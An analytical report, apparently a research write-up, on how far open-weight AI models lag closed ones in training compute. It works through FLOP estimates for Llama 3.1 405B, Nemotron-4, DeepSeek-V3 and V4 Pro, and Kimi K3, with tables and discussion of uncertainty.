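Letting the line break also has a drawback, because a break near the end of the data depends on a handful of recent releases. The growth rate after the break determines whether the lag seems to be growing or shrinking. If two or three modest releases lower growth in the last open-weight segment from fivefold to threefold, the formula above gives a lag that grows by almost four months a year.

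The Chinese study groups models by country, so it cannot be used to measure the open-weight lag, especially in 2024, when an American company developed the largest open-weight models. Some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and some American models are open-weight, such as Meta's Llama. Epoch AI's study of capabilities has the same limitation because it also compared countries. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

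### How far the 2024 result can be trusted

The position of the frontier depends on very few of the hundreds of models in the sample. Between mid-2023 and the publication of Epoch AI's report, the open-weight compute record went from Llama 2 70B, through Falcon-180B and Llama 3 70B, to Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta trained three of these four models. The record rose 45-fold in about a year, nine times what the long-run trend of the closed frontier would give, and that rate is not plausibly sustainable. This jump affects a comparison of records more than a trend line fitted to 2018–2024, which smooths it out.

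The choice of date matters just as much. In May 2024 the largest open-weight run was Llama 3 70B, and the largest closed run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio between them converts to a lag of about 14 months. By August Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B and the largest closed run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the same conversion gives a lag of two months. Because of that one release, a report written in spring could have concluded that open-weight models were not keeping up, and one written in autumn, as Epoch AI's was, that they were.

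Epoch AI gives a "Low-precision" label to its compute estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the two closed runs that mattered most for dating the lag in 2024. The test-score method is typically off by a factor of 2.2. If the Gemini estimate is off by that much, the two-month lag of August 2024 becomes either an eight-month lag or a lead of about four months for open-weight runs.

Using more closed models would help only partly, because their compute estimates are not independent. Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported that its closed model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. That would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over to any figure that developers state relative to GPT-4, and fitting a line through ten closed models would not average out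 this shared error as it would independent ones.

These weaknesses affect the measured lag in different directions. The top-ten rule would lengthen it, Meta's July release shortened it, and the errors in the closed figures could do either. The evidence fits a lag of about a year in late 2024, but it also fits a lag of half that. The data could not support a claim that the lag had changed by a few months since the Falcon paper, because the two publications used different measures and either number could be off by more than the difference between them.

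### The forecast about Llama 4

In 2024 many people expected Meta to publish the weights of its next generation of models, Llama 4, and TIME noted that the gap could shrink further if it did. *Beyond the Binary* says Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly.

The forecast's reasoning about Meta was sound. Meta had the chips and the money for runs nearly as large as the largest closed ones, and its compute had been growing at least as fast as that of the leading closed laboratories. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in July 2024 that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry. But no other open-weight developer was on a comparable path, so the forecast depended on Meta neither falling behind nor changing its mind.

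Meta did release Llama 4 with open weights, but *Beyond the Binary* reports that the models underperformed expectations, while DeepSeek's releases narrowed the capability gap. The prediction of a smaller gap was therefore partly right, but not for the expected reason. The forecast relied on Meta using more compute, whereas DeepSeek got close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of it. This also makes the forecast a bad test of the compute lag, because a narrower gap in test scores after 2024 is not evidence that open-weight runs had caught up in size. If the narrowing came from a developer with less compute, the compute lag may well have lengthened.

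### Has anyone repeated the compute measurement?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject from January 2025 to October 2026, contains several updates on how far open models trail, but none of them compares training compute. They compare scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tests of hacking skill and on a test of furniture assembly. On the index, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. These lags are shorter than the year reported in 2024, but they were measured differently, so the difference may not mean that open-weight developers have closed most of the gap. The 2024 estimates themselves ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the measure.

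Other groups also measure the gap in capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. A separate study with the same title as Epoch AI's 2024 report, *How far behind are open models?*, uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. It finds a gap several months longer on the eight benchmarks with private questions than on the nine with public ones. One explanation is that open-weight developers gain more from training on public questions or tuning their models towards them. Compute comparisons avoid this problem because they don't depend on benchmark scores.

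SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter on chips and AI, divides the history into benchmark eras and describes Llama 2 70B, from mid-2023, as the first open model that approached the frontier. But training Llama 2 70B took about a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which converts to a lag of two years.

Researchers probably switched to test scores because they are easier to get than compute figures. Anyone who can buy access to a closed model can test it the week it comes out, but its training compute stays unknown unless the developer discloses it or leaves enough clues to estimate it. In 2024 Epoch AI could still roughly estimate the compute of the closed runs that mattered for the comparison. Its 2026 table lacks figures for several of the newest closed models, and the lag in compute can't be measured without a figure for the largest closed run.

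The open-weight half of the calculation can still be done, and Epoch AI has published part of it. In August 2025 its researchers Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman reported that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight language models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had trained on 20 times more text per parameter than the Chinchilla research recommends. For example, the ratio was 19 for Falcon-180B and more than 300 for the mixture-of-experts model DBRX.

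This ratio says something about compute, because operations depend on the product of parameters and tokens. Writing r for tokens per active parameter,

training compute ≈ 6 × r × (active parameters)²

If r grows 3.1-fold a year, so does compute, even when models stay the same size. To match fivefold growth at the closed frontier, the number of active parameters would also have to rise by 27% a year. Open-weight developers who hold that number steady to limit running costs would fall about 3.5 months further behind in compute each year, by the formula from the Falcon discussion. However, Somala and Edelman measured the ratio across open-weight models in general, and it may grow at a different rate in the largest runs.

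In Epoch AI's newsletter in April 2026, Anson Ho compared the company-wide compute spending of leading closed laboratories with that of smaller Chinese developers. The comparison gives some idea of which developers could afford a record run, but not of how large any run was or when it took place.

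## How did the lag change from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest open-weight model was probably LLaMA 65B, which Meta had released a few weeks earlier under a non-commercial licence. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *From Words to Watts* (2023). Counting the operations in that training run gives 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/38 of Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4. Sixteen months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4.

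### Six open-weight releases

The table lists the large open-weight runs between those dates. GPT-4 was the largest closed run until December 2023, when Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Open-weight run | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 ÷ this run | Largest closed run of the day ÷ this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 26 | 26 |
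| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| DBRX | Databricks | March 2024 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.55 | 1.3 |

DBRX is the only one of the six that never held the open-weight record, because Falcon-180B was already larger. Nemotron-4 held it for just 39 days.

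The ratios to GPT-4 depend on an estimate of its training compute, which OpenAI withheld from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the ratio falls from 10 to 0.2 over the year, and at the high end it falls from 54 to 1.2. The estimate therefore affects whether the ratio ended below 1, but the fall is 47-fold either way because GPT-4's compute cancels out.

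The ratio to the largest closed run fell less, about 20-fold, because Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4. That was still a small increase for sixteen months. At fivefold growth a year, the closed record would have risen about 8.5-fold, to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost five times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The gap therefore narrowed partly because Meta scaled up very fast and partly because no closed developer released a much larger model. Missing data might explain some of the apparent slowdown in closed models. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o's compute as unknown in its benchmark table, and the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it gives elsewhere is estimated from test scores.

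### The Llama 3.1 405B run

Meta published far more about this run than OpenAI or Google did about theirs. Its Llama team gave the inputs for the operation count in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's team calls Llama 3.1 405B's training compute almost 50 times that of the largest Llama 2 model, while Epoch AI's figures give 47. The difference comes mostly from the Llama 2 figure, because Meta's paper gives 1.8 trillion tokens of training text and Epoch AI used 2 trillion in its estimate.

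Meta appears to have set the compute budget before the model's size. It trained small models with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, found the best size at each budget, and extrapolated. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP the fit suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. To keep training stable, it chose a dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters, over a mixture of experts. A dense model takes more compute to train than a mixture of experts of the same total size. DBRX trained on 12 trillion tokens, not many fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, but with 36 billion active parameters it took about a fifteenth of the compute.

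Meta's hardware disclosures allow a separate check of the counted total. The run used up to 16,384 H100 chips. According to the copy of Meta's model card in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, it took 30.84 million chip-hours, which is 78 days if all the chips ran throughout. It probably lasted longer, because Meta also lists a configuration with half as many chips. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in those chip-hours, so the counted total is 35% of peak.

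Meta reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%, which looks too high unless one allows for stoppages. During one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and Meta attributes 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the job nearly every time, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. The chips spent a little over 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Taking 90% of the chip-hours at 41% utilisation gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 7% above the count.

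Some of that 7% may be real compute that the count leaves out. After the main phase, Meta trained the model on about 800 billion more tokens in long sequences. The paper describes this as a separate stage after the 15.6 trillion tokens, but does not quite make explicit that these tokens are additional. If they are, the count rises to 4.0 × 10²⁵ and the two methods agree to within 2%. I don't expect any plausible correction to change the compute estimate by more than about 10%, which would shift the lag by less than a month.

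Meta increased its training compute within a single year mainly by using more chips for longer. The 70B model in *Llama 2* (2023) took 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100s. Llama 3.1 405B took 18 times as many chip-hours, on chips with about 3.2 times the peak speed.

### Sixteen months or seven?

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was the first open-weight run with more compute than the central estimate for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The forward-looking lag is therefore 16 months. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, was the first closed run with at least as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, so the backward-looking lag is about seven months.

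The 16-month lag is the time it took before anyone could download a model trained at GPT-4's scale. It is the relevant figure for someone who cares about a fixed amount of compute, for example because they think models above it can do something new or dangerous. The lag does not change when closed developers train something bigger, so it does not measure how far an open-weight developer trails the newest closed models.

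The seven-month lag measures how recently closed developers had passed the scale of the largest open-weight run when it was released. That describes Meta's position in July 2024 better, but it is of little use for predicting when an open-weight model will match Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Llama 3.1 405B used less compute than Gemini's estimated total, so the wait for an open-weight model to match Gemini was already seven months when Meta released its model, and it was still growing.

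TIME's figure of 16 months for the lag in capabilities covers the time between the same two releases, so it is not independent evidence. An open-weight model had matched GPT-4 on some tests earlier. Epoch AI measured Llama 3 70B at 38% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 33%. On the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition questions, Llama 3 70B scored 22% and GPT-4 scored 21%. These differences are within the margin of error or close to it, which suggests that Llama 3 70B matched GPT-4 on both tests 13 months after GPT-4's release, with less than 40% of GPT-4's estimated compute.

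By July 2024, the relevant comparison was with closed models newer than GPT-4. Meta called its model "the first frontier-level open source AI model" in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). Independent scores roughly support this. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* lists a score of 128 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released ten weeks earlier, and two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

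The backward-looking figure is much less reliable than the forward-looking one because the estimate of Gemini's compute is too rough to show whether Google's run or Meta's was larger. If Gemini's run was smaller, the next candidate is GPT-4o, whose imputed compute matches that of Meta's model to two digits, and the lag drops to two months. If the GPT-4o estimate is also too high, no closed model had reached this scale and the lag is undefined. If GPT-4's compute was near the top of its estimated interval, it already exceeded that of Llama 3.1 405B, and the lag is 16 months. The lag also depends on which date is used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google announced the model in December 2023 but opened it to the public only in February 2024, and counting from February gives a lag of five months.

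### Did Nemotron-4 catch up first?

Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024, five weeks before Llama 3.1 405B. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens, the last trillion in a separate phase with a different mix of text. Counting operations from the model's parameters and training tokens gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The report doesn't say how long the run took, but Epoch AI worked it out from other details. In the main stage, each training step processed 2,304 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 9.4 million tokens, and took 8 seconds. At that rate, 9 trillion tokens take 89 days. Over that time, 6,144 H100s running at 41% of peak would perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, very close to the count.

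That is 10% to 14% below the central estimate for GPT-4 and well inside its interval, which starts at 8.2 × 10²⁴. Whether Nemotron-4 caught up with GPT-4 therefore depends almost entirely on GPT-4. One can put rough odds on it by treating the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a different width on each side of the central estimate:

| First open-weight run at least as large as GPT-4 | Forward-looking lag | Rough probability |
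|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 13 months | 4% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 15 months | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months | 51% |
| None by July 2024 | more than 16 months | 9% |

The percentages are only as reliable as the interval they are based on, but the lag barely depends on which model matched GPT-4 first. Llama 3.1 405B is the most likely, at slightly better than even odds, and choosing Nemotron-4 instead shortens the lag by one month. The lag would still be 16 months without Llama 3.1 405B, because Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 2 one day later. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as its figure for GPT-4, though the Mistral estimate is rough and the model's licence is non-commercial.

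Nemotron-4 also shows that a run's compute can be a poor guide to the model's ability. It had more than twice the compute of Llama 3 70B, but in Nvidia's tests the untuned version scored only slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (81.1% against 79.5%). Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1 70B with the same compute as Llama 3 70B, yet in Meta's published comparison it solved 68% of the MATH problems, while the tuned version of Nemotron-4 solved 41%.

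### The backward-looking lag of the earlier runs

The smaller open-weight runs are compared with closed runs from before GPT-4. The largest documented closed run of 2022 was Google's PaLM 540B, announced that April, which used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The last column of the next table measures each open-weight run's lag behind a smooth trend line instead of actual releases, as the time since the line was at that run's compute. The line passes through GPT-4's estimated compute in March 2023 and assumes that closed compute grew fivefold a year before and after.

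| Open-weight run | First closed run at least as large | Backward-looking lag | Lag behind the smooth line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | PaLM 540B, April 2022 | 15 months | 28 months |
| Falcon-180B | GPT-4, March 2023 | 6 months | 19 months |
| DBRX | GPT-4, March 2023 | 12 months | 28 months |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 months | 20 months |
| Nemotron-4 340B | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months | 16 months |
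| Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 7 months | 12 months |

The backward-looking lag grew from 6 months to 15 between Falcon-180B and Nemotron-4, even though the open-weight compute record rose almost fivefold. This happened because GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM. Any open-weight run that falls between the two is compared with GPT-4, so its lag is the time since GPT-4's release in March 2023, however much compute the run used. In June 2024, someone tracking only this measure would have concluded that open-weight developers had been losing ground for nine months. The lag then halved when Llama 3.1 405B surpassed GPT-4's compute.

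Runs near the edge of a step are affected most. DBRX, at 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was barely larger than PaLM. If Databricks had trained it on 5% less text, it would have been compared with PaLM, and the lag would have been 23 months instead of 12. Similarly, the lag for Llama 2 70B is 21 months instead of 15 if Megatron-Turing NLG counts as the first closed run of that size. Microsoft and Nvidia announced that model in October 2021. It had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

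The smooth line gives a more sensible history, with a lag of 28 months in July 2023, about 20 in the following autumn and spring, and 12 by July 2024. Its figure for Falcon-180B, 19 months, is close to the 18 months its developers reported, although they may have measured the lag differently. However, the line can rise above the compute of any closed model yet released. In July 2024 it stood at 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Closed developers had returned to the line by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that run at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly the line's value at the time. Part of the catch-up in mid-2024 therefore depended on a temporary pause in closed releases.

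Averaging the backward-looking lag day by day between the releases of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 405B also gives about 12 months. I would prefer to quote a year for mid-2024 and give 7 and 16 months as the answers to two narrower questions.

The two-month lag depended on very few developers. Without Meta's models, the largest open-weight run at the end of July 2024 was Mistral Large 2 or Nemotron-4, and its compute ratio to Gemini 1.0 Ultra converts to a lag of six to eight months. Without Nvidia's and Mistral's models as well, the largest was still Falcon-180B, and the same conversion gives 19 months. By that date, the largest Chinese open-weight model with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's table was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirteenth of Llama 3.1 405B.

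## How much compute did the Chinese open-weight models after Llama 3.1 405B use?

Most Chinese open-weight models released after Llama 3.1 405B used far less training compute than it did. Between December 2024 and January 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) released a series of models that Epoch AI estimates used between 3 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵. The runs grew in 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 10²⁵ FLOP, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 probably used about twice that, around half of Llama 3.1 405B's total.

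### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the company gives both inputs for an operation count, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's run took 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek's. The two developers trained on almost the same amount of text (15.6 trillion tokens for Meta), so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters each token passes through, which is 405 billion in Meta's model and 37 billion in DeepSeek's.

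DeepSeek also reports its hardware, which allows a check on the FLOP count. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed on 16-bit numbers. At peak speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and the FLOP count is 35% of this. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B also gives 35%. Llama's run was 11.6 times as large as DeepSeek's in chip-hours and 11.5 times as large in counted FLOP.

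That agreement is probably less close than it looks, because DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. V3's peak is therefore between 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁵, and its utilisation between 17% and 35%. DeepSeek's chips were probably less busy than Meta's. Even if every chip had run at its full 8-bit speed for all 54 days, the total would have been half of Meta's.

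Both figures depend on DeepSeek's own reporting. Outsiders can work out the number of active parameters from the published weights, but not the token count or the chip-hours. If DeepSeek had understated one of these, it would have needed to understate the other by a similar factor to keep the utilisation plausible.

After pretraining, DeepSeek used 119,000 chip-hours training the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 on the remaining phases. If those hours delivered as much compute per hour as pretraining did, they add 4.7% to the pretraining compute and bring the total to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's table.

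The report is also the source of the widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure is therefore a poor measure of what the model cost the company, though it covers the same final run as the FLOP count. At the same price, Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours would cost about $62 million.

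### Why a model with more parameters can need less compute

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, two-thirds more than Llama 3.1 405B, but took less than a tenth of the compute to train because of its mixture-of-experts design.

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a dense model like Meta's, every token goes through one large feed-forward network per layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many smaller networks per layer, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest.

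In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. The other 248 do no computation on that token in the forward pass, and because they don't affect the prediction, they need none in the backward pass either. The next token may go to different experts, so every expert gets trained over the full run, but the average expert processes only one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion.

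This is why the operation count uses only the active parameters. Doubling the number of experts while the router still picks eight would nearly double the model's size but barely change the run's compute. If DeepSeek-V3 had been a dense model with 671 billion parameters, training it on the same text would have required 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times what the actual run used and well above Meta's run.

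*Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on a Moonshot AI model with 384 experts per layer, describes what the company's researchers called a sparsity scaling law, in which adding experts while holding compute fixed consistently lowered the model's error on text it had not seen. This explains why developers with a fixed amount of compute keep building models with more total parameters. The finding comes from one team's own experiments, though, and it can't hold without limit, because each expert is trained on less text as the number of experts grows.

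A mixture-of-experts design has drawbacks that a FLOP count doesn't capture. The chips must hold every parameter in memory, including those a given token doesn't use. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on clusters of 64 or more accelerators. The router also has to spread tokens evenly, or a few experts end up processing all of them and the model is in effect much smaller. DeepSeek handles this by adding a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few.

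Training can also become unstable, which is why Meta kept its 405B model dense. DeepSeek had no such trouble with V3, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeated sudden jumps in the error of V3's much larger successor and traces them to outlying values in the expert layers. Returning to an earlier saved state fixed each jump only temporarily. DeepSeek's eventual remedy slowed training by about 20% while it was on, so they used it only after a jump.

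When measuring a lag in training compute, it would be a mistake to correct for this by counting a mixture-of-experts FLOP as worth more than a dense one. Closed developers can use the same design and usually don't disclose whether they do, so the correction would apply only to the open models.

### The runs of 2025

The next table gives Epoch AI's figures for the largest Chinese open-weight models up to January 2026. It also includes Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from 2024. For comparison, it adds the American open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and the closed Chinese model Qwen3-Max.

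| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B ÷ this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 |
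| Qwen3-Max (closed) | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took more compute than any of the later open-weight models in the table. Each token uses all 72 billion of its parameters, about twice as many as a token uses in DeepSeek-V3. So when Chinese developers moved to mixture-of-experts models, their open-weight models became several times larger by total parameters, while their training runs used less compute.

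A model with more total parameters can take less compute to train. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-235B has less than a quarter of K2's total parameters but took 60% more compute. It has 22 billion active parameters, so Epoch AI's compute figure implies that Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Moonshot AI or Meta had used.

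The table has fewer separate training runs than rows. DeepSeek-V3.2 is derived from V3, and Kimi K2 Thinking from K2. Epoch AI gives GLM-4.5, the first model in Z.ai's series, the same 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP as GLM-4.7, which suggests that one pretraining run accounts for most of both. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5 also appears to include all of K2's run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on text and images together, and AgentWiki, an online knowledge base and not a strong source, puts the amount at 15 trillion tokens. Adding K2's 15.5 trillion tokens and multiplying by 6 and by the 32 billion active parameters gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. The new training alone was therefore only about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

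Epoch AI labels most of these entries "Likely", and the interval for that label is wide enough that Kimi K2.5 could have used more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. That interval is far too wide for models with published inputs.

OpenAI and Meta also trained their 2025 open-weight models with small runs. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI's speculative compute estimate for GPT-5 is 13 times larger than the figure for gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI evidently could have trained a bigger open-weight model and chose not to. For Meta's Llama 4 models from April 2025, Epoch AI lists 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick, both with 17 billion active parameters.

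Some Chinese developers also did larger training runs for closed models. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max probably took about three times as much compute as its largest open-weight Qwen3 model, although the estimate is speculative. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes ByteDance's closed Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10²⁵, but no DeepSeek or Kimi model.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek published the weights of two V4 models in 2026. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which makes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3. The larger, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active ones, and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

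6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is three times the count for V3 and about a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's. Most of the increase over V3 came from training on 2.2 times as many tokens, while the number of active parameters grew 1.3 times. The two models are roughly a year and a half apart, so that is a doubling every year, compared with the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured at the frontier.

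The result is 3% below 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but it leaves out more than 3% of the compute. It omits V4 Pro's extra module that learns to predict a further token ahead, which adds roughly one layer's work to the model's 61 layers. It also omits the stretches of training that DeepSeek repeated after instabilities. After pretraining, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist version of the model for each of several areas, such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The result excludes these phases too, and DeepSeek gives no compute figure for them. Epoch AI's estimate for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is 18% above its estimate for V3, on which R1 was based. An addition of that size would put V4 Pro at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reasonable estimate is that V4 Pro took about 10²⁵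 FLOP, and very probably slightly more.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It published the weights about ten days later under its own licence, which is more restrictive than the usual open-source ones. In the announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company says that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. That is true of total parameters, but for most of that period its models had taken less compute to train than Qwen2.5-72B.

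K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, roughly twice the first estimates. Diogenes and Oratis give 104.2 billion in *Kimi K3*, their study notes on Moonshot AI's technical report, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which examines the released configuration, gives 104 billion. Before the weights were released, the news article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion. At that point, Moonshot's announcement had disclosed only that 16 of 896 experts were active for each token.

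The 50 billion is exactly what one gets by applying the share of experts in use (16 ÷ 896, or 1.8%) to all 2.8 trillion parameters. This shortcut fails because attention layers, and the shared experts that many of these models also have, work on every token. It fails in the same direction for every model whose numbers are known:

| Model | Experts used per token | That share of all parameters | Actual active parameters |
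|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 21 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 8 of 384 | 22 billion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 6 of 256 | 7 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 of 384 | 25 billion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 50 billion | 104 billion |

Compute estimates made this way are too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Assuming 50 billion active parameters and V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens would have put K3 just below 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as V4 Pro. The same token count now gives more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

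The other input is the number of training tokens, which the announcement doesn't include. K3 costs 6.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the compute can be calculated for any assumed amount of text:

| Assumed pretraining text | Basis | Compute (FLOP) | Share of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion tokens | same as Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 26% |
| 30.5 trillion tokens | K2 and K2.5 together | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
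| 33 trillion tokens | same as DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 54% |
| 40 trillion tokens | implied by Epoch AI's figure for Llama 4 Scout | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 66% |
| 61 trillion tokens | needed to match Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

The bottom of this range is unlikely, because it would mean that Moonshot AI tripled its model's active parameters but trained it on no more text than it used for K2, while its competitors were training on twice as much. The best guess seems to be about 2 × 10²⁵, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. K3 would then have used more compute than any earlier Chinese open-weight model discussed here.

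To match Llama 3.1 405B in pretraining alone, K3 would have needed about 61 trillion tokens, roughly 50% more than the largest amount in the table. Compute from later phases could make up some of the difference. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, Moonshot AI trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into a single model. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated environments for the model to act in, during training and evaluation. But if K3's pretraining took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the later phases would have had to use almost as much again for K3 to match Llama 3.1 405B. That is possible for a model trained so heavily on long tasks, though the published figures don't show it.

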